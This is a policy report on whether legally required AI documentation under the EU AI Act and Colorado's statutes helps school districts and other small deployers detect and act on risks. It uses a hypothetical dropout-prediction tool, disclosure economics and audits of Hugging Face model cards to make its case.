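# Does required AI documentation help schools and other small deployers detect risks?

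## What developers must hand over, and what would count as oversight

AI documentation is the written information a developer gives others about what its AI system is for, what data went into it, how it performed in tests and where it tends to fail. Most organisations that use AI did not build it. A hospital, employer or school district that buys a finished product usually cannot examine the model inside, and depends on the seller for much of what it knows about the product's weaknesses.

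Several governments have responded by making documentation compulsory. The European Union's AI Act and a Colorado statute both require developers to describe certain systems to the organisations that use them. A US rule covered predictive tools in hospital record software from 2025 until its withdrawal in 2026, and New York City requires employers to publish audits of automated hiring tools. These are all forms of mandated disclosure, a legal duty to give people information that lawmakers expect will help them make better decisions. With AI, lawmakers hope the buyer will read about a weakness, watch for it, and limit or stop using the system if it appears. That is a lot to expect of a buyer with few staff. School districts are a fair test of whether such buyers can do it, because they make decisions about children and often have very small technical teams.

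### From the model to the school

Three organisations are usually involved. A developer builds an AI model or system and writes its documentation. A vendor sells a finished product, often with another company's model inside it. A deployer uses the product in its own work. Many vendors now build on a general-purpose model, which can be used for many tasks, such as the large language models behind chatbots. The AI Act calls the developer a "provider" and includes in that term any company that has a system developed and sells it under its own name (the definition appears beside the text of *Article 13* on artificialintelligenceact.eu). A vendor is therefore usually a developer in law too, and has to write its own documentation.

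A hypothetical school district with 2,000 pupils and one IT coordinator buys a tool that predicts which pupils will drop out. The vendor trained the predictor on old records from much larger districts. Every Monday the tool processes attendance, marks and disciplinary entries, gives each pupil a risk score, and sends school counsellors a list of the pupils with the highest scores, with a sentence or two explaining each score. The tool generates these explanations using a general-purpose model that the vendor licenses from a large AI company.

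At least five documents could describe some part of this product.

| Document | Author | Reader | In the district's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model card: a structured statement of a model's intended uses, training data, test results and limits | Developer of the model | Anyone, if the developer publishes it | One probably exists for the language model, and perhaps none for the predictor |
| System card: a longer report on capabilities, tests and risks | Developer, mostly the large AI companies | The public | Covers the language model only |
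| Documentation for companies that build on a general-purpose model | Developer of that model | Vendors | Stops with the vendor |
| Instructions for use | Provider of the high-risk system, here the vendor | The deployer | Comes with the product |
| Technical file | The same provider | Regulators | Stays with the vendor until an authority asks for it |

The technical file has the most detail on design, data and testing, but the district has no right to it. The system card is public and can run to hundreds of pages, but it covers the component that writes the sentences, so the coordinator can't learn from it whether the predictor misjudges some group of pupils. She depends on the vendor's instructions for use for that information.

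### The AI Act as amended in July 2026

The Act's main documentation duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists four such uses in education: deciding on admission or assigning people to institutions, evaluating learning outcomes (including where the results steer a pupil's learning), assessing what level of education someone should receive or can access, and detecting prohibited behaviour during tests. Dropout prediction is not listed by name, so whether it is covered depends largely on how the vendor words the tool's intended purpose. If the scores decide which pupils move to a different programme, the tool is very probably covered. A vendor that sells the same scores as a prompt for a phone call home can argue that it is not. Article 6(3) lets providers take a listed system out of the high-risk category when it performs only minor or preparatory tasks, but never when it profiles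 people, and predicting a pupil's behaviour from personal records is profiling.

If the district were in the EU and its tool were high-risk, Article 13 would govern what it receives. The instructions for use must be "concise, complete, correct and clear" and, in the consolidated wording that the European Commission's *Article 13* reproduces, "relevant, accessible and comprehensible to deployers". They must state the tool's intended purpose, the accuracy deployers can expect and the metrics behind it, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could reduce that accuracy or put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk. They must also describe the human oversight measures and the maintenance and updates the system needs.

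The vendor has to report performance for specific groups of people, and information about input and training data, only "when appropriate". For a school, performance by group may matter most, since an average over all pupils can hide a high error rate among, say, those still learning the language of instruction. Article 13 also does not specify how much expertise the instructions should assume. Instructions that suit a hospital group's data scientists could be too technical for a lone IT coordinator, and making them complete enough for the data scientists would probably make them too long for the coordinator.

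Article 26 requires a deployer to use the system in line with the instructions and monitor it on the basis of them, according to a summary by RTR, the Austrian broadcasting and telecommunications regulator. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. Where it controls the input data, it must ensure that the data suit the purpose and are sufficiently representative. It must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months and inform people when the system makes or supports decisions about them. If staff have reason to think the system presents a risk as the Act defines it, the deployer must report this and suspend use of the system.

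Article 27 also requires public bodies, and private ones that provide public services, to write an assessment of how a system could affect people before they first use it. The assessment covers how and how often the deployer will use the system, which groups it is likely to affect, the specific harms they face, the arrangements for human oversight, and what happens if a harm occurs. The analysis of harms must take account of what the vendor disclosed under Article 13, so someone at the school has to consult the instructions. However, a deployer in a similar case can rely on an earlier assessment or on one from the vendor, so the school may not need to consult them.

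Article 53(1)(b) covers the language model inside the tool. It requires the developer of a general-purpose model to keep documentation up to date and make it available to companies that intend to build the model into their own systems, so that those companies understand its capabilities and limits and can meet their own duties. The minimum contents, listed in Annex XII, include the tasks the model can perform, its acceptable-use policy, its architecture and size, the formats of its inputs and outputs, the technical means of integrating it, and the type and origin of its training data. Free and open-source models are exempt unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The documentation is meant for the vendor, so anything in it that a counsellor ought to know reaches her only if the vendor includes it in the instructions for use.

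Article 53 has applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. The Act's ban on systems that infer emotions in schools, except for medical or safety reasons, has applied since February 2025. The high-risk duties do not apply yet because the Digital Omnibus, an amendment of July 2026, postponed them. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, Article 13 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, which include education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Articles 26 and 27 will also apply to schools from 2 December 2027. As of December 2026, no European school has a legal right to Article 13 instructions. Nobody can have observed what schools do with them, so evidence has to come from similar documents and similar readers.

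### Colorado: the documents without the duties

Colorado's legislature linked documentation to duties of this kind in 2024 and removed the link in 2026. Its AI Act of May 2024, SB 24-205, required both developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Levi and Ghaemmaghami's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* lists annual impact assessments and a risk-management programme among the act's requirements. Developers had to give deployers what they needed to complete their impact assessments, and the act mentioned model cards as one way of doing so. Deployers with fewer than 50 employees could be exempt from the assessments and the programme under certain conditions, but a district of 2,000 pupils would normally employ more people than that. The act never took effect. According to the law firm Davis Polk, industry and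 eventually the White House objected to the breadth of its obligations, the state delayed the start date to 30 June 2026, and Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026.

The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, covers automated decision-making technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision in education, employment, housing and several other fields. A developer must make the following available to each deployer, in a form that the deployer can reasonably understand:

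- a general statement of intended uses and known harmful or inappropriate uses
- the categories of training data, as far as the developer knows them
- known limitations and risks, and circumstances in which nobody should use the system
- instructions for appropriate use, monitoring and human review
- whatever the deployer needs for its own notices to the people affected

The developer must also notify deployers of material updates. Alston & Bird, another law firm, likens the package to a model card and points out that the new act does not exempt small businesses that deploy AI. (LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* reports a conditional exemption for employers with 40 or fewer staff, but the signed text contains none.) The list does not include test results, so a vendor could comply without stating how often its predictor is wrong, which Article 13 would not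 permit.

The deployer's duties shrank much further. A deployer must tell people that it uses such technology, explain an adverse decision within 30 days, and keep records for three years. On request, it must also offer correction of wrong data and a human review, though the review is required only as far as is "commercially reasonable". It has no duty to assess or monitor the system, even though the developer must send instructions for monitoring. The act's definition of a meaningful human review requires a reviewer with access to enough information to understand the output's intended use and material limitations. A school may therefore not need the developer's documentation until a decision has gone against a pupil and a parent has asked for a review.

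Documentation can affect legal liability even if the deployer never reads it. In a discrimination case under Colorado law, courts must divide fault between developer and deployer, and the developer is liable only for uses that it intended, documented, marketed or otherwise provided for. If the vendor's paperwork warns against scoring pupils with short records and a counsellor relies on such a score anyway, fault could shift towards the district, even if no one there had seen the warning.

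Draft rules from the Colorado attorney general's office would fill in some of the detail. *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (Colorado Department of Law, 2026), published in August, would require "midstream developers", vendors that build another company's covered technology into their own products, to obtain the upstream documentation and pass it on to customers. Article 53 of the AI Act has no such requirement. Developers would also have to name the kinds of decision for which a system is unsuitable, and cite legal authority whenever they withhold information. In the accompanying *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (Colorado Department of Law, 2026), officials asked the public what information is "most likely to be read by Deployers", which the office evidently has not settled. They also asked whether developers should have to disclose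 their test results, or state that they had done no testing.

A revised draft followed on 6 October. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce, welcomed the draft's choice of the narrower of two tests for material influence, while EPIC, a privacy organisation, joined consumer groups in urging stronger rules. Under the narrower test, as worded in the August notice, a system's output may not count as material influence if the person deciding had the knowledge and authority to judge independently and gave other information significantly more weight. If a counsellor studies the attendance record and talks to the pupil before acting, the dropout tool could therefore fall outside the statute, and the vendor would no longer have to document it. The act also excludes "student support processes"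 that do not materially influence a consequential decision, so a vendor can also avoid the duty by marketing its tool for support alone.

Developers must hand over the documents from 1 January 2027, a date that Zweifel-Keegan (2026) still gave in *A view from DC* on 20 November. In April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block the 2024 act, and the US Justice Department intervened on its side. The attorney general agreed to hold off enforcement. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* quotes the resulting court order, which also covers any replacement act from the same legislative session. The order bars enforcement over violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported that the suspension still held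 in early October. Unless the court rules first, the attorney general, the only official who can penalise developers for failing to deliver the documents, will be unable to act when the duty begins.

The Colorado act is better read as covering public school districts, but this is an inference. The AI Act's definition of a deployer names public authorities, whereas Colorado's covers "a person doing business in Colorado" that deploys covered technology, which fits a public body awkwardly, and does not mention school districts. However, the Colorado act lets deployers subject to FERPA, the federal law on pupil records, meet several duties through their existing procedures, including "any applicable district complaint or appeal process". These provisions would have little effect if districts were outside the act, because FERPA binds schools that take federal education money, which means almost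 all public schools and few private ones. The education examples in the August draft do not resolve the question, since one concerns scholarships at a secondary institution under FERPA and the other concerns admission to a private high school.

### Oversight and its six conditions

Oversight means detecting a risk and being able to change or stop the tool's use. A coordinator who discovers that the tool misjudges some pupils, but cannot alter its settings or get anyone to listen, is not exercising oversight. Neither is a superintendent who can cancel the contract at any time but never hears of the problem. Colorado's human review falls short of oversight in this sense, because overturning one pupil's result does not change how the tool scores the other 1,999.

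Six conditions must be met before a document produces oversight. A hypothetical flaw in the district's tool shows how they work. When a pupil arrives mid-year, the attendance system has no entries for the earlier months, and the tool counts those days as absences. As a result, newcomers get high risk scores for no good reason.

1. The vendor has to produce the document, and to do the work that its contents depend on. If its engineers never compared newcomers with other pupils, they have nothing to report.

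2. The contents have to be accurate and relevant. Results averaged over forty large districts may be perfectly true and still tell a small one, with thirty arrivals a year and a different attendance system, very little.

3. The document has to reach the right person. The vendor may attach it to the contract, which goes to the business office. The counsellors, who see the Monday list and know which pupils are new, never receive it.

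4. That person has to read it. For the IT coordinator it arrives in August, along with several hundred laptops to set up before term.

5. She has to understand it. A line stating that the tool "imputes missing attendance values as absent" describes the flaw exactly, but only to a reader who connects it with pupils who have just moved. Accuracy figures are no easier. Suppose that 60 of the 2,000 pupils would in fact drop out, and that the tool flags 80 per cent of them and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the rest. It produces 48 correct flags and 194 false ones. The vendor can truthfully advertise an accuracy of about 90 per cent, although four out of five pupils on the list would have stayed in school, and a tool that flagged nobody would score 97 per cent.

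6. Someone has to act on it. The coordinator could ask the vendor to change how the tool treats missing days, tell counsellors to ignore the scores of recent arrivals, or persuade the superintendent to switch the tool off. Each of these takes time and some standing in the organisation, and the first also needs a vendor willing to change its product for a small customer.

Oversight fails if any one of these six conditions fails. If, for illustration, each condition held in 80% of cases, independently of the others, all six would hold in only about 26% (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26). A law can therefore secure good documents and still produce little oversight. In both the EU and Colorado, the developer's duties mainly affect the first two conditions and go no further than getting the document to the district. From December 2027, Articles 26 and 27 will put some pressure on European schools to read the document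 and act on it. In Colorado, a district can leave it unread until a parent asks for a review.

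## What theory predicts when the reader is small

The case for compulsory documentation rests on four premises. First, the seller knows things about the product that the buyer does not. Second, the seller gains by keeping some of them quiet. Third, a buyer who learned them would choose differently or use the product with more care. Fourth, the seller would then improve the product because it had lost sales or expected to. Loewenstein, Sunstein and Golman (2014), in *Disclosure*, a review of the economics and psychology of such laws, treat the first two premises as typical of markets where lawmakers require disclosure, and both hold for AI tools sold to schools. The other two depend on the buyer, and both are doubtful when the buyer is a district with one IT coordinator. Economists have nevertheless described two processes that could protect a weak buyer. Competition may push sellers to reveal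 bad news without being required to, and better-informed customers may force improvements that reach everyone.

### Unravelling, and why it stops short

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that buyers can infer unfavourable information from a seller's silence. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) summarises this "unravelling" argument. The firm with the best news discloses it. Buyers conclude that the silent firms have worse news, so the second-best firm discloses to show that its news is better than the rest, and so on.

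Suppose five vendors sell dropout predictors worth $10,000, $20,000, $30,000, $40,000 and $50,000 a year to a district that cannot tell them apart. The district will pay the average, $30,000, for any of them, so the vendor of the best tool gains $20,000 by publishing its test results. The four tools without published results are now worth $25,000 on average, so the vendor of the $40,000 tool publishes too. The average then falls to $20,000, and the vendor of the $30,000 tool publishes. That lowers the average to $15,000, and the vendor of the $20,000 tool publishes. If the last vendor stays silent, the district can infer that its tool is worth $10,000.

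If school technology worked like this, vendors would disclose their test results without a law requiring it. But that prediction depends on several assumptions, and each looks weak in the district's case.

The theory requires that sellers be unable to lie. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* notes that Grossman and Milgrom assumed anti-fraud laws strong enough to keep sellers truthful. A vendor can obey such laws and still mislead buyers by reporting accuracy on whichever test data make the tool look best. The coordinator could count how many recent arrivals appear on the Monday list, but she could not measure how often the tool misses those who will later drop out, because there may be only one among thirty arrivals a year.

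The result also requires that sellers have the information and that buyers know they have it. Lecture notes from Duke University (2025) list this condition alongside costless disclosure. If a vendor reports no comparison between newcomers and other pupils, a school can't tell whether the vendor never made one or made one and disliked what it found. Colorado's new act requires developers to disclose "known" limitations, so a vendor that never made the comparison may have less to disclose.

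The cost of testing can also keep vendors from publishing. If credible testing adds $12,000 to the cost of each sale, the two best vendors in the example still publish. The third would gain only $10,000 by publishing, because it would get $30,000 instead of the $20,000 average of the remaining tools, so it and the two below it do not publish. The total cost of testing is about the same however many customers a vendor has, so the cost per sale is highest for vendors with few or small customers.

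The assumption that buyers notice silence has the most direct evidence against it. If districts in the example draw no conclusion from missing results and keep paying $30,000 for any untested tool, the two worst vendors stay silent and collect $20,000 and $10,000 more than their products are worth. Loewenstein and colleagues cite research on films that studios released without showing them to critics first, usually because they expected bad reviews. These films initially did better than films that critics had seen and panned, which suggests that audiences did not take the lack of reviews as a bad sign. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a laboratory game in which senders disclosed good news and withheld bad, and many receivers trusted silence too much unless they received repeated feedback on their mistakes. A district that buys a dropout predictor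 once every several years gets very little such feedback.

A mandate can fix some of this, because lawmakers can require tests, make every vendor bear the cost and punish false statements. Loewenstein and colleagues think mandatory disclosure may be justified where buyers fail to draw conclusions from missing information. But a buyer who overlooks a missing error rate may well overlook a printed one too, which limits what the law can achieve.

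### Whether a few careful buyers protect the rest

The district may not need to read the documentation if enough other customers do. Schwartz and Wilde (1979), in *Intervening in Markets on the Basis of Imperfect Information*, observed that some shoppers compare several stores while others buy at the first. Sellers in a mass market usually cannot tell the two groups apart cheaply, so they have to offer everyone the terms that attract shoppers who compare.

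Their model gives the share of comparers that a market needs. In their example, a clothes dryer has a marginal cost of $200, fixed costs add another $200 at the most efficient level of output, and no buyer will pay more than $500. At the competitive price of $400, each sale contributes $200 towards fixed costs. A seller that raises its price to $500 earns $300 a sale but loses every customer who compares. If more than a third of customers do so, it keeps less than two-thirds of its sales, and two-thirds of $300 is $200, so the higher price does not pay. In general, the share of comparers must exceed

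1 − F / [s(P − c)]

where F is the firm's fixed cost, s the output at which its average cost is lowest, P the most that buyers will pay and c the marginal cost. Schwartz and Wilde cited surveys in which at least 35% of people buying goods such as dryers visited two or more stores, which would be just enough.

The argument concerns price, but they extended it to contract terms, and one could also extend it to the quality of an AI tool. A few large districts with data teams would read the documentation, find the flaws and demand fixes, and small districts would get the fixed product. This works only if vendors treat all customers alike. A shop selling dryers does not know which customers have compared prices, but a school vendor knows its customers and negotiates with the big ones. The legal scholars Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010), in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, observe that businesses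 can limit good terms to customers who read the contract. Their example is the cable company Comcast, which let customers opt out of compulsory arbitration if they wrote within 30 days of receiving the agreement, so anyone who had not read it was bound to arbitrate.

For careful buyers to protect careless ones, both must also want the same things. A large district whose attendance system imports records from a pupil's previous school would never see the newcomer flaw, so it would have no reason to complain. Schwartz and Wilde noted that poor consumers often buy in separate markets, where comparison shoppers may not shop.

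Hosted software gives small districts some protection, because vendors often run one version for all customers and fixing it for everyone can cost less than making a separate repair for one customer. If the predictor misread dates of birth everywhere, a single complaint from a large district would probably lead the vendor to fix it for everybody. Informed buyers are therefore likely to get vendors to fix the defects that large and small districts share, but not those that appear only in small districts.

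Ben-Shahar and Schneider object more fundamentally that if there were enough sophisticated buyers to discipline sellers, a mandate would be unnecessary because those buyers would already have obtained the information. This argument is too strong, because careful buyers may exist but find comparison difficult. Schwartz and Wilde advised considering ways to make comparison easier when a market is uncompetitive. Standard documents could do that for a data team, even if a coordinator working alone never opens them.

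### Two illustrations of the odds and the cost

The six conditions for oversight give a rough sense of how often a document would help. The probabilities below are illustrative assumptions, and nobody has measured them for school districts.

| Condition | Assumed probability | Chance that all conditions so far hold |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor produces the document | 0.9 | 90% |
| It is accurate and relevant | 0.6 | 54% |
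| It reaches the right person | 0.5 | 27% |
| She reads it | 0.3 | 8% |
| She understands it | 0.5 | 4% |
| Someone acts on it | 0.5 | 2% |

If regulators enforced the vendor's duties perfectly and raised the first two figures to 1, the final result would still be under 4%. The 0.3 figure for reading is not pessimistic, because researchers have measured much lower rates for some consumer disclosures.

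If each of the six figures is the chance that a condition holds given that all the earlier ones do, multiplying them gives the exact chance that all six hold. If the figures are separate averages across all districts, multiplying them assumes that the conditions are independent, which they probably are not. Without independence, the chance that all six hold could be anywhere from zero to 30%, the smallest of the figures.

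In practice, the same districts tend to do well or badly at everything that happens after delivery. Suppose one district in five has a specialist, and each of the last four probabilities is 0.9 in those districts. To keep the averages in the table unchanged, the four probabilities in the other districts must be 0.4, 0.15, 0.4 and 0.4. The overall success rate then rises from 2% to about 7.5%, but it is 35% in districts with a specialist and 0.5% in the others. A small district without a specialist therefore does worse than the original 2%, even though the average is higher. Some conditions may also conflict. A vendor that adds every relevant detail makes its document more accurate but less likely to be read, which would push the success rate below 2%.

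The second illustration asks whether the coordinator ought to read the document at all. Assume a 2% chance that the tool has a serious defect, a 30% chance that reading would reveal it in time, and a loss of $200,000 if nobody finds it. Reading is then worth

0.02 × 0.30 × $200,000 = $1,200

to the district. If reading properly takes $2,000 of staff time, the district loses $800 on average by doing it, and a sensible superintendent would tell her to set up the laptops instead. A large district could reach the opposite conclusion from the same document. If the loss grows with enrolment, at $100 a pupil, while the cost of reading stays fixed, reading pays only above about 3,300 pupils.

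Now suppose that 1,000 districts of this size use the same product, with the same defect. One careful reading would still cost $2,000, but it would be worth $1.2 million if all the districts received the findings and acted on them. If each district did its own reading, together they would spend $2 million. Loewenstein and colleagues describe this problem for product information in general. Such information resembles a public good because others can benefit from what one buyer has paid to learn, so too few buyers pay. This is the economic reason for having someone review a product once on behalf of many districts.

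The $200,000 loss may be an underestimate, because part of the harm from a bad predictor falls on pupils and may never appear in a district's accounts. If the full loss were $400,000 and the district bore half, reading the documentation would be worth $2,400 to the community but only $1,200 to the district, which decides whether to approve the staff time. A legal duty to read it could correct for that, but a district with fifty such products would need $100,000 of staff time to read about them all.

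### Ben-Shahar and Schneider's general case

Accumulation is central to Ben-Shahar and Schneider's case against mandated disclosure in general. They found several hundred disclosure statutes in California, Michigan and Illinois alone, on subjects such as loans, surgery, car repairs and dog breeding. They also surveyed the empirical studies of whether such laws work, and concluded that the laws regularly fail and that the failure is inherent in the method.

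In their view, the success of mandated disclosure depends on too many people doing too many things well. Lawmakers must choose the right information and resist adding more after every scandal. Sellers must interpret the mandate, assemble the data and present them without evasion. Readers must notice the disclosure, understand it and know how to weigh it, while coping with all the other disclosures in their lives. Shortening a document makes that disclosure less overwhelming but risks leaving out what matters, and it does little to reduce the number of documents.

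They also argue that disclosure does harm. It uses up attention that people could give to more useful information, and its fixed costs weigh most on small sellers. It gives lawmakers an easy way to appear to have dealt with a problem, which delays stronger rules. It also gives the most help to educated and well-resourced readers, who need it least, while everyone pays for it. The two kinds of district in the calculation above show how that could happen with AI tools. Ben-Shahar (2014), in *More Than You Wanted to Know*, a summary of the book that he and Schneider later wrote, concluded without qualification that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good".

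The 2010 article is more guarded and includes two exceptions: very simple information can work, as when Los Angeles County made restaurants display a hygiene grade, and people who make a decision regularly become expert at it. The second exception matters here because most of the evidence concerns individuals facing an unfamiliar choice, such as a patient or a borrower. A large district with a procurement office buys repeatedly and employs specialists. The district of 2,000 pupils is also an organisation, but its coordinator is more like the borrower because she may choose a predictive tool only once in her career.

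The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* disputes the general verdict, accusing Ben-Shahar and Schneider of overreaching and of ignoring many situations in which mandates do seem to work. Fung, Graham and Weil (2007), in *Full Disclosure*, studied eighteen disclosure policies and found them frequently ineffective or counterproductive. Ben-Shahar and Schneider reached a similar conclusion, but Fung, Graham and Weil also tried to explain why some policies succeeded.

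*The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004) describes a cycle in which new information changes what users do, and disclosers notice and respond. The cycle works only if the information becomes part of the routines people already use to make decisions. Users must see how it serves their goals, be able to understand it, and get it in a suitable form when and where they make the decision. Disclosers have routines too, and they must be able to see why users have changed their behaviour and have a reason to care.

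The Los Angeles grades met all these requirements. Diners see an A, B or C in the window while deciding where to eat, and can go to another restaurant instead. Research that Fung and colleagues cite found that restaurants with high grades gained revenue and those with a C lost it, that hygiene improved, and that fewer people went to hospital with food-related illness. By contrast, US states' attempts to disclose medical errors failed. Errors were hard to define and easy to conceal, and patients, who often had little choice of hospital, kept relying on the advice of doctors and relatives.

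The school's paperwork resembles the hospital case more than the restaurant one. The instructions come with the product, so they arrive after the district has chosen it. The counsellor makes her decisions on Mondays from a list of names, without the documentation at hand. A warning beside a newcomer's score would fit her routine far better than the same warning on page 30 of a manual. The vendor's side of the cycle is also weak, because the vendor may not notice that a small customer has stopped trusting the scores and would lose little if that customer left.

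### Effects on authors whom nobody reads

A document might improve a product even if no customer opens it, because someone at the vendor has to write it. Loewenstein and colleagues call this the "telltale heart effect", after Edgar Allan Poe's murderer, who confesses because he imagines that the police can hear his victim's heart. They report that calorie labels had little or no effect on diners in most studies. But researchers found that five fast-food chains in areas with calorie-labelling laws had added more healthy main dishes than four chains elsewhere, although average calories changed no differently in the two groups. Energy labels on appliances also seem to have influenced manufacturers more than shoppers. Fung and colleagues report that manufacturers promised drastic cuts in toxic pollution almost a year before the public first saw the figures.

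Something similar could happen with AI. An engineer who has to fill in a section on how well the product works for each group of pupils may run the comparison for the first time, find the newcomer flaw and fix it before the product ships. Of all the arguments for documentation, this one depends least on what the small district does. But it applies only where the law requires the test, and Colorado's law does not.

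The menu and pollution results may also not carry over to instructions for use. Those disclosures were public, so companies had reason to fear journalists, campaigners and competitors, whereas instructions for use go to customers. Loewenstein and colleagues suspect that sellers overestimate how many people pay attention to disclosures, and ask whether the effect will last once sellers learn otherwise. A vendor will learn this fairly quickly if customers never ask about its documentation.

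Disclosure can even make the people who disclose behave worse. Cain and colleagues asked people to imagine advising someone on the number of jelly beans in a jar and earning a $50 bonus if that person guessed too high. Respondents thought it less unethical to exaggerate when the other person knew about the bonus. In related experiments, disclosing an adviser's conflict of interest left the adviser better off and the person advised worse off. Loewenstein and colleagues call this moral licensing, in which advisers who have given a warning feel less responsible for what follows. The experiments concerned conflicts of interest, not product defects, but a vendor that has listed a weakness may similarly feel less need to fix it.

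### Blame without power

A warning can also change who is held responsible for the harm. Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that mandated disclosure places risk and responsibility on the inexpert person making the choice. A company that has formally complied can then defeat a claim that would otherwise have succeeded. They cite a 2006 case against the phone company Cingular. The customer had had unlimited time to review an arbitration clause, so a US federal court refused to strike it out as unconscionable, regardless of whether he had read or understood it. Colorado's division of fault between developer and deployer could work against a district in the same way.

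The district may be unable to act on the warning, which could then be used as evidence against it. Fung and colleagues found that labels on hazardous substances at work had little impact, partly because workers could not easily change jobs or alter their conditions. A small district in the middle of a three-year contract has similarly few options. It cannot retrain the model, it may not find a better vendor, and its threat to leave does not worry the current one.

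Still, the objection does not apply equally to every warning. If the vendor writes "do not use scores for pupils enrolled for less than one term", the district can comply with almost no effort, and it is fair to hold the district responsible if it does not. A warning that "accuracy may vary between populations" gives the coordinator nothing to act on and gives the vendor a defence. Documents can also fix blame on the vendor. A vendor that states an error rate makes a claim that others can disprove, and one that recommends its tool for placing pupils in programmes cannot easily say later that it never intended that use. Documentation can therefore protect the district or expose it, depending on how specific the law requires the documentation to be and whether the district can act on what it learns.

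### Three fallacies in AI transparency policy

In January 2026, Shen, Liu and colleagues at Stanford University applied much of this criticism to AI. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* examines laws that make developers describe their training data, chiefly California's AB 2013 and the EU AI Act, and identifies three fallacies.

They call one the specification gap, meaning that the information a law requires is often not what its purpose needs. Lawmakers want training data to represent the people a system will affect, but the laws mostly require descriptions of the data. To check representativeness, an auditor would need a large random sample or the whole dataset. Even then, the auditor could not tell whether the system is biased, because developers can correct for unbalanced data during training or introduce bias by other means. For the school, a list of the districts that supplied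 the vendor's records would be a poor substitute for error rates among newcomers.

The enforcement gap is the difference between what the law requires developers to disclose and what they accurately disclose. Supporters of AI documentation often compare it to nutrition labels, so Shen and colleagues examined how well regulators enforce nutrition labeling rules. In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration sampled products at random and found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content. The agency later stopped random sampling, and between 1998 and 2008 it obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels. Claims about training data are harder to check than vitamin content because an outsider with access only to the finished model usually cannot confirm them. AB 2013 does not assign enforcement to a particular agency, and the likely penalty is at most $2,500 per violation. Honest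 disclosure may expose a developer to a far more expensive copyright or privacy suit, so breaking the disclosure law may be cheaper.

The impact gap remains even if disclosures are well chosen and true, because readers may not understand them or may have no better product to turn to. If every capable language model has learned from much the same internet text, knowing this doesn't help a buyer choose between them. Developers may also comply without changing anything, for instance by describing their sources as "publicly available online content". After the United States required labels for sesame, an allergen, more foods listed it as an ingredient, because over-reporting it was less risky for companies than leaving it out. AI vendors have the same incentive to list every possible limitation, which would make the one that matters to a small district harder to find.

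Shen and colleagues wrote about training data and largely about the general public, so not all of their findings apply to instructions that a vendor writes for a paying customer. The specification and enforcement gaps do apply, because they arise before anyone reads the documentation and would be as much of a problem for an expert as for the coordinator. Shen and colleagues recommend narrower aims, standard formats and support for intermediaries who can analyse disclosures for others. The $1.2 million calculation also suggests that intermediaries should do the reading, but they can find a defect only if the developer has recorded it or supplied enough information to reveal it.

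## Audits of what AI documentation contains

The first two conditions for oversight are that the developer produces a document and that its contents are accurate and relevant. Researchers test these conditions with content audits, in which they collect many documents, check each one against a list of topics and count how many cover each topic. Audits work well for testing whether developers produce documents and reasonably well for testing whether the contents are relevant. They provide little evidence about accuracy, because the researchers usually have only the document and cannot check its claims against the model.

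Most of the large audits draw on Hugging Face, a website where companies and individuals publish models for others to download. Each model there can have a model card, and researchers can copy all the cards at once. The instructions that vendors write for schools are not public, and none of the audits below sampled them.

### Model cards on Hugging Face

Cards have become more common. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) found them for 60% of the site's models in July 2024, up from 43% in October 2022, the date of the snapshot used in Liang and colleagues' 2024 study. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) put the share at 66% of three million models in September 2026, but did not check whether the cards contained useful information.

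In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on 11 January 2026. They found that 498 (99.6%) had a model card, 376 (75.2%) had fields specific to safety, and 106 (21.2%) had an acceptable-use policy, which lists what users may not do with the model.

The safety figure is probably too high, because Chae and colleagues searched the cards for keywords from a list of AI risks published by NIST, the US standards agency. A card that only admits that nobody tested for bias would match. They found terms for information security in the cards for 288 models, terms for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers for 256, and terms for harmful bias for only 183. Bias is probably the most relevant of these risks for a school, and the cards for almost two-thirds of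 the models had no keyword for it. Many safety sections consisted of disclaimers such as "may generate harmful content" and did not describe how the developer had tested the model or what had gone wrong.

Rao and colleagues looked at the whole site, including the many models that few people use, and found much less. They searched 461,181 cards for sections on risks, limitations, bias or misuse, and found one in 64,116 (14%). About 85% of these gave no substantive information on risk, nearly always because the author had left Hugging Face's template unfilled. Only 9,668 cards, or 2% of the total, named any risk, and most of these shared their wording with another card. Rao and colleagues suspect that people who adapt an existing model often reuse its risk section. In October 2022, about 13% of cards had named a risk. The decline may have more to do with an increase in minor uploads than with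 established developers writing less. A school vendor would more likely build on one of the popular models that Chae and colleagues examined.

Where authors did write warnings, some were as vague as "makes mistakes", while others named a language, dialect or length of text that the model handled badly. Only the specific warnings would help a counsellor decide which pupils to double-check.

Rao and colleagues also used a language model to help sort 37,401 mentions of risk into categories, and compared the mentions with 869 cases in the AI Incident Database, a collection of news reports about AI failures and harms.

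| Category | Share of risks in model cards | Share of recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 44% | 27% |
| System failures and limitations | 37% | 24% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 13% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 8% |
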